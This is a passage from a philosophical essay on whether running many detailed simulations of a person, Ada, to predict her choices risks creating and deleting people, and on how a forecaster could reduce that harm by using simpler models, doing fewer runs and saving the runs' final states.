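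The need for accuracy makes this worse, because the questions for which a detailed simulation is most useful are also the ones for which it is most likely to be a person. To predict what Ada will say about her grief for her father, for example, a forecaster would probably need a model that represents her memories, her moods and how they affect one another.

People who side with Searle or Beisbart have less reason to worry, because they doubt that an ordinary computer has experiences when it simulates a brain, but they would need to be very confident to ignore the problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the simulated Ada is a person. The 1,000 runs are nearly identical, so probably either all of them are people or none is. The forecaster is therefore taking a 10 per cent chance of creating and deleting 1,000 people to predict what Ada will do with a button.

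She could reduce the possible harm without settling the philosophical question. She could use the simplest model that answers her question, leave out the wasp, and do fewer runs, since 100 would show well enough that Ada usually presses green. She could also save the final state of each run instead of deleting it, so that anyone in it could continue later, although this would not help a simulated Ada who had already been stung.
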